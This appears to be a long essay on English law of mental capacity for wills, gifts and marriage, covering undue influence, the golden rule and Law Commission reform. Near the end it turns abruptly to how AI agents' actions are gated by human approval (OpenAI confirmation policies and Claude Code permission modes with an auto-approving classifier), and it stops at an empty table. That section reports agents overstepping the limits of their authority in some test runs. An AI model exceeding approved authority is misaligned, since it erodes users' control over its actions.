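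A properly signed, rational will is usually enough to show that the testator knew and approved its contents, but a judge who finds the circumstances suspicious will ask for more proof. The suspicion in *Key* was "by no means overpowering", according to the case summary *Key and Another v Key and Others*, but the judge, Briggs, still required further proof. He set the will aside because knowledge and approval had not been proved and for lack of capacity. Mental Health Law Online's *Key v Key* reports his view that bereavement can impair testamentary capacity, because depression is more likely to impair a person's ability to decide than their ability to understand.

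Suspicion is stronger when the main beneficiary helped to arrange the will. In *Tociapski v Tociapski* (2013), the beneficiary took an active part in preparing the will and had control over the frail testator, who had probably not read the draft or the letters confirming its terms. Law Journals' *Tociapski v Tociapski* reports that the beneficiary therefore had to show "to a high degree of proof" that the testator knew what was in the will.

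This requirement catches mistakes and tricks that a capacity test would miss. But a testator who has forgotten a child may still know every line of the will and approve exactly what he signs, in which case only the capacity test protects the child.

### Presumed undue influence

A person may understand a gift and still make it only because somebody else has too much influence over them. In *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge (AP)* (Bingham, Nicholls and colleagues, 2001), the House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, gave the leading account of how a court can find such influence without direct evidence of pressure. The cases concerned wives who had mortgaged their share of the family home to secure their husbands' debts.

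Anyone who alleges undue influence has to prove it. Lord Nicholls explained that it is normally enough to show that the giver trusted the recipient with their affairs or came under the recipient's control, and that the transaction calls for an explanation, unless the recipient then provides one. If the recipient is the giver's solicitor, doctor or trustee, the law presumes the influence, and the challenger need only show that the gift calls for an explanation. The law does not presume influence between spouses, because there is nothing strange about a wife giving her husband a large financial benefit.

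Nicholls wrote that the law presumes undue influence only when a gift calls for an explanation, because otherwise the presumption would cover a child's Christmas present to a parent. He added that the greater the disadvantage to the vulnerable person, the more convincing the explanation must be. The amount at stake therefore matters here, as it does in *Re Beaney*, but it affects how convincing the recipient's explanation must be rather than how much the giver must be able to understand.

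A gift can fail even if the recipient did nothing wrong. In *Hammond v Osborn*, a man gave Mrs Osborn almost 92% of his assets, although she had not asked for this. Martin Nourse, the judge in *Re Beaney*, said that such a gift could stand only if the giver had made it after "full, free and informed thought", as the High Court noted in *Kicks*. In *Goodchild v Bradbury*, which Asplin discussed in *Gorjat*, a man gave land next to his house to his great-nephew and later signed a statement that he did not think the great-nephew had pressed him. The trial judge upheld the gift because of that statement, but the Court of Appeal held that there was still no proof that the man had known and understood what he was doing.

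A missing explanation can therefore be decisive once undue influence is presumed, even if it proves nothing about capacity. That is why Joyce Smith's gift failed in *Kicks v Leigh* even though her grandchildren had not proved incapacity. The rule puts pressure on the person with the most reason to arrange good advice in advance, usually the recipient of the money.

### What independent advice must contain

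Independent advice is a common way to rebut the presumption of undue influence. Nicholls warned that it is only evidence, since a person may fully understand a gift and still be acting under someone else's influence. The quality of the advice also varies. He called it the most disturbing feature of some of the appeals, and the wives' lawyers argued that the whole system was a charade.

He therefore set out a "core minimum" for a solicitor advising a wife who guarantees her husband's debts. The solicitor should:

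- explain the documents and their practical consequences, including that she could lose her home or become bankrupt;
- explain how serious the risks are, which means discussing the size of the loan, the amount she could owe, the bank's power to change the loan without asking her, and any other assets that could repay it;
- tell her clearly that she has a choice;
- check whether she wants to go ahead, or would rather he negotiated with the bank.

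The solicitor must meet the wife face to face, without the husband, and avoid technical language. He must also explain why he is there. According to the Law Society's *Undue influence*, he must tell her that the bank will rely on his involvement if she later claims that she did not understand.

The solicitor should give the wife his opinion of the guarantee, but the decision is hers. The Court of Appeal had wanted him to satisfy himself that she was free from improper influence, and to stop acting for her if he was not satisfied and she went ahead. Nicholls thought this went much too far, because a competent adult may make a bad bargain for her own reasons. The solicitor should refuse to act further only if it is glaringly obvious that someone is grievously wronging her.

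Nicholls also allowed the same solicitor to act for the husband, provided there was no conflict of interest, largely because a separate solicitor would cost more. This seems the weakest part of the scheme. A wife may not speak openly to her husband's lawyer, as Nicholls acknowledged, and a lawyer who depends on the husband's business has a reason not to question her closely.

The list would need adapting for a gift. If the widow wanted to give her house to her daughter, a solicitor would have to explain that the widow might have no right to stay there and that her other children would inherit little. The solicitor should also mention alternatives, such as leaving the house to the daughter by will. Nobody had discussed joint ownership with Takoto MacKay before she helped to pay for her daughter's house.

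In *Waller-Edwards (Appellant) v One Savings Bank Plc (Respondent)* (2025), the UK Supreme Court considered when a bank must insist on this advice. A couple had borrowed £384,000 together, and the bank knew that £39,500 of it, about a tenth, would pay off the man's own car loan and credit card. The Court of Appeal had considered the loan as a whole and treated it as joint borrowing, for which the bank did not have to take any precautions. The Supreme Court held instead that if more than a trivial part of a joint loan pays one borrower's debts, the bank must take the steps in *Etridge* to protect the other.

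Lady Simler, who gave the judgment, rejected any scale of greater or lesser precautions. A lender cannot measure the risk of undue influence in a relationship, but it can see from the proposed loan whose debts the money will pay. The rule will sometimes require an unnecessary meeting for a couple when neither partner is under undue influence. But a bank clerk can apply it without knowing how rich the customer is, unlike the sliding scale in *Re Beaney*.

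### The golden rule

The best-known precaution for wills is to have a doctor witness or approve the will of anyone who is old or has been seriously ill, as Mr Justice Templeman told solicitors to do in the 1970s. The doctor should be satisfied that the testator has capacity and should record the examination. *In re Simpson Deceased; Schaniel and Another v Simpson and Others* quotes Templeman as calling this "one golden rule which should always be observed", however straightforward the will or tactless the suggestion.

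Solicitors have not always welcomed the golden rule. After *Key*, a practitioner complained in a letter to the Law Gazette that most elderly clients are of sound mind and would take grave offence. Most family doctors would also be reluctant to do the assessment, or feel unqualified, and would probably charge a substantial fee. Ashby points out in *The 'Golden' (But Not Compulsory) Rule* that even Templeman did not follow the rule when he changed his own will in 2008, and his family ended up in court.

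Judges do not treat a missing medical report as proof of incapacity. In *Allen v Emery* (2005), quoted in Mondaq's *has the golden rule lost its lustre*, the judge called the golden rule "no more than prudent guidance" and said that capacity depends on the evidence as a whole. In *Carr and others v Beaven and others* (2008), the judge compared complaints about the lack of a doctor's opinion to crying over spilled milk. He found that the testator had capacity because there was clear evidence of it and the testator had rational reasons for his choices.

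A dispute can still be harder to resolve when no doctor was involved. Briggs said in *Key* that the solicitor's failure to follow the rule had "greatly increased the difficulties", the Law Gazette reports. In *Hinton v Leigh* (2009), a man named Victor told a non-practising barrister in his nursing home that the people in his will were terrible and were after his money. Without involving a doctor, she drew up a document revoking the will, according to the judgment published by the National Archives. A test at the time suggested moderate dementia, and he had turned against several relatives for no apparent reason. The judge relied on the medical evidence to hold the revocation invalid. A doctor who examined Victor that week might have prevented the dispute, or at least left better evidence of what he could understand.

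### When the doctor misunderstands the will

A medical report is of limited use if the doctor does not know what the will changes. The Court of Appeal judgment in *Hughes v Pritchard* (Asplin, 2022) describes how this happened to Evan Hughes, a retired builder who farmed on Anglesey. For many years he had intended to leave his farmland to his son Elfed, who had looked after it for about 38 years. Elfed died in September 2015. That December Evan scored 47 out of 100 on the Addenbrooke's test, which indicated a moderately severe impairment.

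In 2016 Evan gave instructions for a new will. Most of the farmland would benefit Elfed's widow and sons, but 58 acres, which an expert later valued at £490,000, would go to Evan's other son, Gareth. The solicitor, Manon Roberts, suggested a medical certificate, and Gareth said he would like to avoid one if possible. She asked Evan's family doctor for an assessment anyway. The doctor went through the will with Evan, reported that he clearly understood it, and later witnessed it. Roberts read each clause aloud before Evan signed, and he agreed to them all.

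At the trial the doctor said he had thought the changes were small and only replaced Elfed with his widow and sons. If he had known about the 58 acres, he would have asked Evan why Gareth was getting them. More probably he would have passed the assessment to an independent expert, because he treated several members of the family. Roberts had sent him both wills, but the guidance she enclosed concerned the statutory test and a form about managing one's affairs. She had never asked Evan herself why he was changing his mind about the land.

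The trial judge accepted that Evan had known and approved the will but still held it invalid, partly because he thought Evan could no longer appreciate his long-standing understanding with Elfed or see that the new will did more than tidy up the old one. The Court of Appeal reversed that finding. The law firm Stone King explains that the trial judge had given too little weight to the evidence of the solicitor and the doctor. In *Testamentary Capacity*, Gomer (2022), who had acted for Gareth, quotes the court's conclusion that the judge's finding was "not open to him on the evidence".

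There was good evidence for upholding the will. Roberts had found Evan alert and talkative during a meeting of nearly an hour, and a jointly appointed psychiatrist thought he probably had capacity. But the psychiatrist's opinion relied partly on the family doctor's report, so one misunderstanding affected two pieces of medical evidence. A solicitor can reduce this risk by listing the main changes to the will in the letter to the doctor and asking the doctor to discuss each one with the client.

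### Witnesses and public notice

Section 9 of the Wills Act 1837 requires a testator to sign a will, or acknowledge the signature, in front of two witnesses. The witnesses can later say whether the signature is genuine and whether anyone in the room was telling the testator what to do. But they do not have to read the will or assess the testator's capacity, and they may know nothing about the family. Mrs Beaney's witnesses did not notice that she could not understand what she was signing.

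Witnesses are also unlikely to notice pressure applied at home the week before. Evan Hughes at least signed his will while Gareth waited outside the room. But when he later transferred company shares to Gareth, he signed the form in January 2017 without the safeguards another solicitor had suggested, and nobody asked the doctor for a fresh assessment. The doctor afterwards told Gareth he doubted that Evan could understand the details. A family can easily skip a precaution that is only advised, whereas a will without the required witnesses is invalid.

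Notice of a wedding, by contrast, lets outsiders learn of the plan before it takes effect. It is most useful when somebody else knows an important fact, such as a recent diagnosis of dementia. It cannot help if nobody who knows the person sees it, though publishing notices online, as the 2026 weddings consultation proposed, would make that less likely. Notice in England would not have stopped AC's ceremony in Pakistan. Notice also does not raise the capacity threshold, so a mother who understands marriage can marry despite her daughter's objection.

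Nobody has to announce a will or a large gift in the same way. If the widow had to tell all her children before giving away her house, the two who stood to lose could raise their doubts while she was still alive to answer them. But they could also pressure her to change her mind. Privacy protects her from that pressure but leaves many disputes until after her death.

### How reliably people judge capacity

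All these rules depend on one person's judgement of what another can understand. Hospital studies of consent to treatment give some idea of how far such judgements agree. *Assessment of the capacity to consent to treatment* (Fassassi, Bianchi and colleagues, 2009) covered 195 consecutive patients on a medical ward of a university hospital. Of these, 38 were unconscious or severely impaired, and a senior psychiatrist judged 14 others incapable of consenting. The researchers compared the psychiatrist's judgements with those of experienced clinicians and with the results of a capacity questionnaire.

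The clinicians agreed with the psychiatrist about 57.1% of the patients the psychiatrist considered incapable and 96.5% of those the psychiatrist considered capable. If the comparison left out the 38 obvious cases, these percentages correspond to the following numbers.

| | Clinicians | Questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Incapable patients identified, out of 14 | 8 | 5 |
| Incapable patients missed, out of 14 | 6 | 9 |
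| Capable patients wrongly judged incapable, out of 143 | 5 | 12 |

The clinicians rarely judged a capable patient incapable, but they missed almost half of the incapable ones. The questionnaire did worse on both counts. Only 14 patients were incapable, so a few different judgements would change the percentages a lot. The study also measured agreement with one psychiatrist, who could have been wrong.

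Marson and colleagues reported in 1997 that physicians disagreed about whether patients with mild Alzheimer's disease could consent to treatment. Such patients are harder to judge than someone who is unconscious, and disputes over wills and gifts often concern people in a similar condition. *Medical Decision‐Making Capacity in Early‐Stage Alzheimer Patients* explains that doctors have no standard procedure, so what they count as capacity can differ widely. Karneboge, von Boehn and Haberstroh (2025), in *Standardization of criteria in MacCAT‐T and MacCAT‐CR for monoclonal anti–beta‐amyloid antibodies*, write that people tend to underestimate capacity in Alzheimer's patients and overestimate it in patients with mild cognitive impairment. Only 4% of psychiatrists use structured tools like those they studied.

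Part of the disagreement may be about what a patient has to understand. Karneboge and colleagues surveyed 21 experts about which facts matter when deciding on a newer type of Alzheimer's drug, and they reached consensus on 90% of the benefits and 88% of the risks. With an agreed list, every assessor can ask about the same points, but two assessors can still disagree about whether an answer shows enough understanding. *Project DECIDE II*, a dementia trial, plans to test this by having experts give a second opinion on recorded assessments.

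Evidence in court cases about wills and gifts often includes scores from the Mini-Mental State Examination, the screening test that Roland Blythe took. The judgments in *Gorjat* and *Kicks* give the scores in four cases.

| Case | Act | Score | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Gorjat v Gorjat* | Transfer into joint names | Never below 27 out of 30 | Capacity |
| *Scammell v Farmer* | Will | 23 to 26 in the later tests | Capacity |
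| *Kicks v Leigh* | Gift of house proceeds | 23 out of 30 | Incapacity not proved |
| *Fischer v Diffley* | Will | 13 out of 28 | Incapacity |

The findings follow the scores, but four cases are far too few to establish a cut-off, and the judges also relied on other evidence. An expert in *Gorjat* accepted that most people who score above 20 have testamentary capacity. The psychiatrist in *Hughes* thought the link between impairment and testamentary capacity was relatively poor, and said that someone with a moderate impairment may or may not have capacity. A high score is therefore useful evidence of capacity, but a middling score is weak evidence either way. A score can also mislead if the comparison group is unsuitable. Jean Gorjat did relatively poorly on one test, but its designers had based it on people with an average age of 36.

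None of these hospital studies tested the same people's capacity to make a will, make a gift and marry, so they cannot show whether assessors in practice apply a higher threshold to one act than to another, or make more mistakes about wills than about marriage. To find out, researchers would need several assessors to judge the same people separately for each act.

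## One statutory test, separate tests, or none

Before Evan Hughes signed his will in 2016, his solicitor sent the family doctor guidance on the statutory test, although the courts later judged the will by *Banks v Goodfellow*. The confusion is understandable, because the Court of Protection applies the Mental Capacity Act when it decides whether a living person can make a will, while a probate court applies *Banks* when it decides whether someone who has died had the capacity to make one.

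Some judges and law reformers would keep the common-law tests for wills, gifts and contracts, while others would use the statutory test for some or all of these acts. A United Nations committee rejects both approaches because it thinks a person's mental abilities should never decide whether their acts have legal effect.

### Keeping the common-law tests

The best legal argument for separate tests comes from the wording of the Act. Parliament defined capacity "for the purposes of this Act", and those purposes mostly concern decisions that someone else may have to make for a living person. A judge who decides whether a woman made a valid gift before she died is not making a decision on her behalf.

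English judges took several years to settle on this reading. In 2009 the trial judge in *Perrins v Holland* remarked that the Act had superseded *Banks*. In *Fischer v Diffley* (2013) another judge used the Act as his starting point for a will, though the defendants had no lawyers and nobody cited the earlier contrary decision to him. In November 2014 two deputy High Court judges rejected that approach within a week of each other. Nicholas Strauss held in *Walker v Badmin* that *Banks* still governs wills, including those made after the Act came into force. Stephen Morris had drafted his judgment in *Kicks v Leigh*, concluding that *Re Beaney* still governs gifts, before he learned of that decision.

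Morris also had to consider the Code of Practice, which lets judges adopt the statutory definition if they think it appropriate. According to the High Court of Justice judgment, he thought this would be appropriate only if the Act "merely encapsulates" the principles in *Re Beaney*, and he was not sure that it did. The Act divides capacity into several abilities, deals expressly with short-term memory and may treat the burden of proof differently. He added that if the two tests were the same, the statutory one would add nothing and he might as well use *Re Beaney*. This is a good answer to anyone who recommends the statutory test as a mere restatement, but it is less persuasive to a doctor, who has to learn both tests.

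The common-law tests are also easier for solicitors to use. The Society of Legal Scholars defended *Banks* in its response to a 2017 Law Commission consultation, quoting a textbook that attributes the test's survival to its "simplicity and common sense". Under *Banks*, a solicitor can ask what the document will do, what the client owns and who might expect a share. Under section 3 of the Act, a solicitor has no such questions to ask until somebody has decided what information is relevant to a will.

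### MM and Baker v Hewston

The case for a single test starts with *Local Authority X v MM* (2007), which concerned a woman with schizophrenia. Mr Justice Munby compared section 3 with the common-law test for consent to medical treatment and found no relevant difference. He then used the same approach for the other decisions in the case, including marriage. He thought it would be "worse than unfortunate" if the same judge had to use significantly different tests in the Family Division and the Court of Protection.

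The Act's history supports Munby. In the 1995 report that led to the Act, the Law Commission described the new definition as expanding on the common-law tests rather than contradicting them, and expected judges to adopt it if they saw fit. The medical test that Munby relied on, from a 1997 Court of Appeal case, resembles section 3, and the judge who set it out quoted *Banks* on how one idea can drive everything else from a sick person's mind. In *Dunhill v Burgin*, Lady Hale thought it unlikely that the Act had introduced any differences. But *MM* was not about wills or gifts, and Strauss declined to follow it in *Walker* because he thought the test for wills differed from the Act's.

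*Baker v Hewston* (2023) offers a compromise. The parties had settled their dispute over a father's last will, but one of his sons had taken no part, so the judge still had to rule on the wills. The High Court judge, who also sat in the Court of Protection, agreed that *Banks* governs a dead person's will, but proposed that judges then check their answer against the Act. If the Act gave a different answer, *Banks* would still prevail, but the judge would have a reason to reconsider.

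To make the comparison possible, he used the first three requirements of *Banks* as the relevant information under section 3. He started from a list that another judge had drawn up for a lasting power of attorney. The person granting it must be able to understand:

- what the power does;
- who the attorneys are;
- what they may do;
- when they may act;
- which assets they may deal with;
- that the person can revoke the power while they have capacity;
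- the advantages and disadvantages of granting it.

A will doesn't give anyone control of a living person's money, so he dropped the items about the attorneys and revocation. The remaining items, which were the effect of the document, the assets, and the reasons for and against, closely match *Banks*.

The two tests agreed on every will he checked this way, which supports his view that they are consistent, but only one of the wills raised a serious doubt. If the tests always agree, the check adds work for little benefit, much as Morris had suggested about gifts.

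If the Act's test and the *Banks* test can give different results, the case for using one test is stronger. Suppose an elderly woman has the capacity to make a will under the Act but not under *Banks*. The Court of Protection could not make a will for her, because it may do so only for a person who lacks capacity under the Act. Any will she signed would fail after her death if somebody proved that she had lacked capacity under *Banks*. She would therefore have no way to make a valid will. If instead she had capacity under *Banks* but not under the Act, she could sign a valid will, and the Court of Protection could treat her as incapable and make a different one.

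### The Law Commission's proposals

The Law Commission's *Modernising Wills Law* (May 2025) recommended using the statutory test for every assessment of capacity to make a will. The Commission found no logical reason for having two tests and considered the difference purely historical. In its view, the result should not depend on which court is deciding or whether the testator is still alive. With a single test, doctors would have less to learn, and improvements in the general law of capacity would also apply to wills. In a survey by CILEx, the professional body for legal executives, 58% of respondents agreed or strongly agreed with the idea.

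The second volume of the Law Commission's *Modernising Wills Law* (2025) contains a draft Bill. Under clause 2, a will made by someone aged 16 or over is invalid unless they had capacity when they made it. The clause keeps the exception in *Parker v Felgate* for a testator who loses capacity after giving instructions. Clause 23(3) provides that references to capacity "are to be read in accordance with the Mental Capacity Act 2005". Neither clause lists what a testator must be able to understand.

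The commissioners would put that list in guidance. They want the Act's existing Code of Practice to explain the elements of *Banks*, and a new code on testamentary capacity to replace the golden rule with more detailed advice. Anyone who prepares a will or assesses capacity professionally or for payment would have to take the new code into account. This duty would not cover a daughter who types her mother's will unpaid, although that may be the kind of will that most needs checking.

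A consultation response on the Bar Council's website argues that this makes little sense, because *Banks* should be left out of a code if it is the wrong test and kept by Parliament if it is the right one. The criticism is misplaced for the first three requirements, which an assessor can use to identify relevant information without setting up a competing test. But it is serious for the fourth, about delusions and disorders of the mind. A code can help people apply the Act, but it cannot make a will invalid on a ground the Act does not contain.

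The change would also take decades to simplify the law. Under the draft Bill, the new test would apply only to wills made more than two months after the Bill becomes law. If a woman of 50 made her will before then and died at 90, a court would still judge it by *Banks*. In June 2026 the government was still considering the report, so *Banks* remains the test.

### Where the tests might give different answers

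The commissioners expect the tests to give different results only for people at the margins of capacity. Some would lose the ability to make a will and others would gain it. The overall standard would be "just slightly different". The table gives four possible examples.

| Testator | *Banks* | Statutory test |
|---|---|---|
| A man who made an odd will shortly after a serious mental illness, with no record of his reasons | The will probably fails | The will might stand, because the law presumes capacity |
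| A mother who cannot understand that equal shares may deadlock the family company | She can make the will | She might fail, if the risk of deadlock is relevant information |
| A woman who cannot weigh her children's claims, for no reason that a doctor can identify | She probably cannot make the will | She can, unless someone proves an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain |
| A father whose dementia has turned him against a son, but who has no false beliefs and can weigh the son's claim | He probably cannot make the will | He probably can |

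Stanley's will of December 2009 resembles the first example. Doctors had diagnosed dementia and compulsorily admitted him to hospital that September, and he made the will about two months after leaving. He left everything to his three children and nothing to his wife, although he had just moved back in with her. There was no record of his reasons. The judge in *Baker* held the will invalid because nobody had proved that Stanley had capacity. He accepted that the Act's presumption of capacity might seem to save the will, but thought that the doubts about Stanley's capacity would rebut it. The judge in *Scammell v Farmer* (2008) thought that the challenger must prove incapacity throughout, and a judge who took that view might have let Stanley's will stand. The burden of proof should rarely decide a case, because there is usually enough evidence to show whether the person had capacity. The Law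 Commission does not expect the presumption to change the result of most disputes.

The second example comes from *Simon v Byford*. Under *Banks*, a testator need not understand collateral consequences, but section 3 treats reasonably foreseeable ones as relevant information. The judge in *Baker* thought this difference was smaller than it looked, relying on the Supreme Court's warning, in a case about sexual relations, that judges should not require more foresight than people with full capacity use every day. But the deadlock in *Simon* was easy to foresee, since the mother had written her previous will to prevent it. A judge who left it out of the relevant information under the Act would have to explain why it was irrelevant. The freedom to make an unwise will does not quite explain that, because a person who is free to ignore a risk may still need to be able to understand it.

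The impairment requirement is likely to matter less often, because most people who challenge a will have some medical evidence. Cockburn's first three requirements do not mention illness, so the change could defeat a challenge to the will of an isolated old man who had not seen a doctor for years. His relatives might prove from his letters that he no longer knew who his children were, but they would still need enough evidence for a judge to infer a cause.

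### Delusions and changed affections

The fourth requirement in *Banks*, that no illness may have changed the gifts, has no direct counterpart in the Act, but the two tests should still give the same result for many delusions. A judge applying the Act could find that the mother in *Clitheroe v Bond* was unable to weigh her daughter's claim, because her false belief about theft stopped her from considering it fairly. In *Bray v Pearce*, the judge's doubt about the woman with a paranoid disorder arose under both tests.

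The father in the table is harder to fit into the Act. He remembers his son, knows how much the son has done for him and understands that the will leaves the son nothing, but his illness has destroyed his affection. This is close to what Cockburn meant by a disorder that might "poison his affections", but section 3 does not require a person to feel what they would have felt when well. Bedford and Brook (2024), in *Reform of testamentary capacity*, warn of "hidden pitfalls" in replacing *Banks*. The commissioners concede that people whose illness has changed their feelings and values might pass the statutory test but fail the present one.

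The judge in *Baker* thought that the fourth requirement could fit into section 2, because both involve a causal link with a disorder. But section 2 requires the impairment to make the person unable to decide, whereas under *Banks* it is enough that the illness changed what the person decided. The father can decide, but would have decided differently if he were well.

It is not obvious that the law should strike down his will. People's affections change for many reasons, and his present feelings are the only ones he has. A court that gives effect to his old feelings may be protecting him from his illness, or overruling him in favour of someone he no longer wants to benefit. Still, Parliament should make that choice openly. If it wants to keep the protection that *Banks* gives to the son, it would do better to add a sentence to clause 2 than to leave the point to a code of practice.

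### General Comment No. 1

The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors the 2006 disability convention, objects to all functional tests, so its argument applies to both *Banks* and the Act. Its General Comment No. 1 (2014) interprets Article 12 of the convention, under which disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others. The committee distinguishes legal capacity, the power to hold and exercise rights, from mental capacity, which varies from person to person. In its view, a lack of mental capacity never justifies taking away legal capacity, and the state should provide support instead.

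The committee's main objections to functional tests are that they discriminate against people with disabilities in practice, and that assessors cannot know another person's mind as well as the tests require.

The impairment requirement in section 2 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005 is a good example of the discrimination that opponents of capacity tests object to. People who cannot understand a mortgage for reasons unrelated to illness or injury can still take advice, sign and live with the result. Most people depend on advice for complicated decisions, and nobody tests whether a healthy businessman understands the trust his accountant recommends.

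The disagreements between hospital assessors described earlier also give the committee some support. But if the clinicians erred, they mostly did so by leaving people free to decide, so their errors are weaker evidence that doctors wrongly take rights away.

*Madness, mobility and modernisation*, an article by the Australian law firm Bartier Perry, describes a similar argument about wills: that the capacity test discriminates against people with dementia or mental illness, and that the law should replace it with supported decision-making or abolish it. Support could include a simpler explanation, pictures, more time or a trusted friend at the meeting. The committee would go further than the Mental Capacity Act's duty to give practicable help, because the person would keep the power to decide even if the help did not work.

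Mrs Beaney's transfer of her house shows the difficulty with this. If the law had ignored her incapacity, her daughter would have kept the house unless someone proved undue influence or a similar wrong. The committee does want safeguards against undue influence by supporters. But a court could hardly tell whether the transfer was Mrs Beaney's own choice without considering what she could understand, which would bring back much of the functional test.

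A person in a coma presents a different problem, because they have no present wish to support. The committee says others should follow the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences, rather than decide what is in their best interests. Critics point out that somebody else is still making the decision, but the change of standard matters. If a man had always meant to leave his money to a donkey sanctuary, a person interpreting his wishes would have to respect that, even if they thought his children needed it more.

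Governments have not generally accepted the committee's reading, and its general comments do not bind them. When Australia and Canada ratified the convention, both declared that they understood it to allow others to make decisions for a person in some circumstances.

A more modest reform would drop the impairment requirement and keep the rest of the functional test. The law would treat everyone who cannot understand a mortgage the same way, whatever the cause, which would address part of the complaint about discrimination. However, the change would expose more people to assessment, including some who are only indecisive or bad with money, and the businessman might have to prove that he understood his trust.

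### What each act would still require

Adopting the statutory test everywhere would not settle how much a person must understand to make a will, a gift or a contract, or to marry. In *MM*, Munby accepted that somebody may be able to consent to a simple medical procedure but not a complex one. The test is the same for both, but the relevant information differs.

The statutory test already applies in the Court of Protection, yet the judges in two marriage cases there, *Re DMM* and *Mundell*, disagreed about which financial effects were relevant information. A statute that requires people to understand the relevant information, without specifying what is relevant, cannot resolve that disagreement.

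The same would happen with the widow's gift of £20,000 to her son. Section 3 does not mention children, so a judge applying it would still have to decide, as under *Re Beaney*, whether she had to understand her other children's claims. Someone supporting her by explaining the gift would likewise have to know whether to mention the other children.

A common definition of capacity would also not settle how contract law should treat the other party. The rule in *Hart v O'Connor* would still protect a buyer who had no reason to suspect the seller's incapacity, unless Parliament changed that rule too.

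## How AI agents' actions are sorted for approval today

An approval requirement is a rule that an AI agent must get a person's consent before taking a certain kind of action. An agent typically needs consent to buy something or send an important message, but not to read a web page. The companies that make the agents set most of these rules, and the rules change quickly. Until August 2026, for example, Anthropic's coding agent normally asked its users before it ran most commands. A second AI model now makes most of those approval decisions.

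### OpenAI's confirmation policies

In July 2025 OpenAI released an agent that could use websites on a person's behalf. According to OpenAI's safety report, the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the agent had to ask the user before finalising anything that affected the outside world, such as making a purchase or sending an email. OpenAI trained it to refuse some tasks even if the user wanted them, including gambling, buying regulated goods and making transfers from financial accounts.

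Oversight also depended on how sensitive the website was. When the agent was using its visual browser in an email or bank account, a feature called watch mode paused it if the user became inactive or left the conversation. The user had to be present but did not have to approve every step.

By April 2026 there were two layers of rules. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) explains that OpenAI sets a policy for high-risk actions, and that developers who build products on the model can add their own confirmation policy. Two products that use the same model may therefore require confirmation for different actions. OpenAI supplies its policy as written instructions, so it can change the rules quickly if it finds a problem.

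OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, lists purchases and certain communications among the actions that need the user's approval. On 29 September OpenAI added a separate policy for "dots", always-on agents that handle recurring work across email, text messages and Slack. Early testing had found weaknesses in how dots asked for confirmation and handled sensitive information. OpenAI reported that revising the policy reduced these problems in the scenarios it tested, including some where the user had told the agent never to ask permission. A user therefore may not be able to turn off every approval requirement with one broad instruction.

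An agent that works for weeks also has to keep track of what each earlier approval covered. OpenAI tested this by giving dots a first task, several related tasks and then a final one. The limits of their authority often changed along the way, and the user did not always announce the changes, so dots sometimes had to infer them from business records and earlier decisions. Moderate oversteps, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, occurred in 8.6% of runs with five tasks in between and 19.7% of runs with ten. OpenAI found no severe breaches.

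Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, sorts actions mainly by where they take effect. It works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer. Under the "on-request" policy in OpenAI's documentation as of May 2026, it acts freely inside the sandbox and asks for approval when it needs to act outside it. Under a stricter policy, it asks before running any command outside a trusted set, and under the loosest policy it never asks.

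By then, users could also send eligible requests to a second agent, in a system called Auto-review. OpenAI says this agent considers the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the action's likely impact. OpenAI also reported that sessions with Auto-review stop for a person about 200 times less often than sessions with manual approval, and that the agent approves around 99% of the requests it receives.

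### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a user asked ChatGPT agent, under the rules of July 2025, to buy a kettle for less than £40.

1. The agent checked whether the task was one it had to refuse. It could buy a kettle, but it would have refused to place a bet.
2. It searched the shops and chose a kettle. It did not need approval for this, because nothing outside had changed yet.
3. If it had to open the user's email in the visual browser, perhaps to find a discount code, watch mode came on and stayed on for the rest of the task.
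4. Before completing the purchase, the agent paused and asked the user to confirm.
5. The user could review the current state of the task, then approve it, correct a mistake or send the agent in another direction.
6. If the user approved, the agent placed the order.

The user alone approved the purchase, and only had to tell the agent to go ahead. Nobody tested whether the user had noticed the price, the seller or the delivery date. OpenAI gave buying the wrong product as an example of a mistake the agent might make. The user could catch that mistake during the pause only if they read what was on the screen.

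The rule about purchases was still in place in September 2026. As of May 2026, OpenAI's *Computer Use*, which covers agents that operate a person's own computer, also advises users to stay present during payments and changes to accounts or security. Users can choose "Always allow" for an app, a standing permission that approves a whole class of future actions at once. OpenAI recommends it only for apps that the user trusts the agent to use automatically.

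### Claude Code's permission modes

Anthropic's Claude Code writes and runs software on the user's computer. The user chooses a permission mode, which determines what the agent may do without asking. The table follows Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* as of September 2026.

| Mode | What runs without asking |
|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files |
| Accept edits | Reading and editing files, and common file commands such as moving or copying |
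| Plan | Reading, plus commands that an automatic check approves |
| Auto | Everything, subject to automatic checks |
| Don't ask | Only tools the user approved in advance |
| Bypass permissions | Everything, with very few exceptions |

Auto mode became the default on Anthropic's individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. Anthropic says that by late November auto mode was the default on every plan for people using a recent version in a terminal or the VS Code editor.

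In auto mode, Claude Code first applies any rules the user has written. It then allows most reading, and most edits within the project folder. Nearly everything else goes to a classifier, a separate model that approves or blocks the action.

The classifier's long default list of blocked actions includes irreversible ones, such as permanently destroying files that existed before the session began. It also includes actions that expose sensitive data, such as sending passwords to an outside service, and actions that affect other people, such as updating a live website or giving somebody access to a shared system. Whether Claude may delete something also depends on who created it. Claude may delete the exact jobs it created earlier in the session, but to delete a stored resource it did not create, it usually needs the user to have named that resource.

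A user can lift many of these blocks, but only by saying specifically what Claude may do. Programmers use a "force push" to overwrite the shared history of a project, which can destroy a colleague's work. If a user says "you can force-push", the classifier still blocks the command, because the user has not said which branch (version of the project) Claude may overwrite. Naming the branch normally permits one force push. The user has to approve later ones separately or grant a standing permission.

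A restriction lasts longer than an approval. If the user says to wait for a review before deploying the software, Claude cannot decide for itself that the review has happened. But the classifier finds such instructions by rereading the conversation, so a restriction can disappear when Claude Code condenses a long session, and Anthropic advises users who want a guarantee to write a rule in the settings.

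The user sees fewer approval requests in auto mode, but still sees some. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The user can also write a rule that makes Claude Code always ask before running a particular command.

There are a few actions the classifier should never approve, including sending a company's code or secrets outside the company. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

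### How often agents ask when they should

The most direct measurements come from OpenAI, which put its agents in situations where they should ask for confirmation and recorded how often they did.

| Type of action | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | GPT-5.5, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
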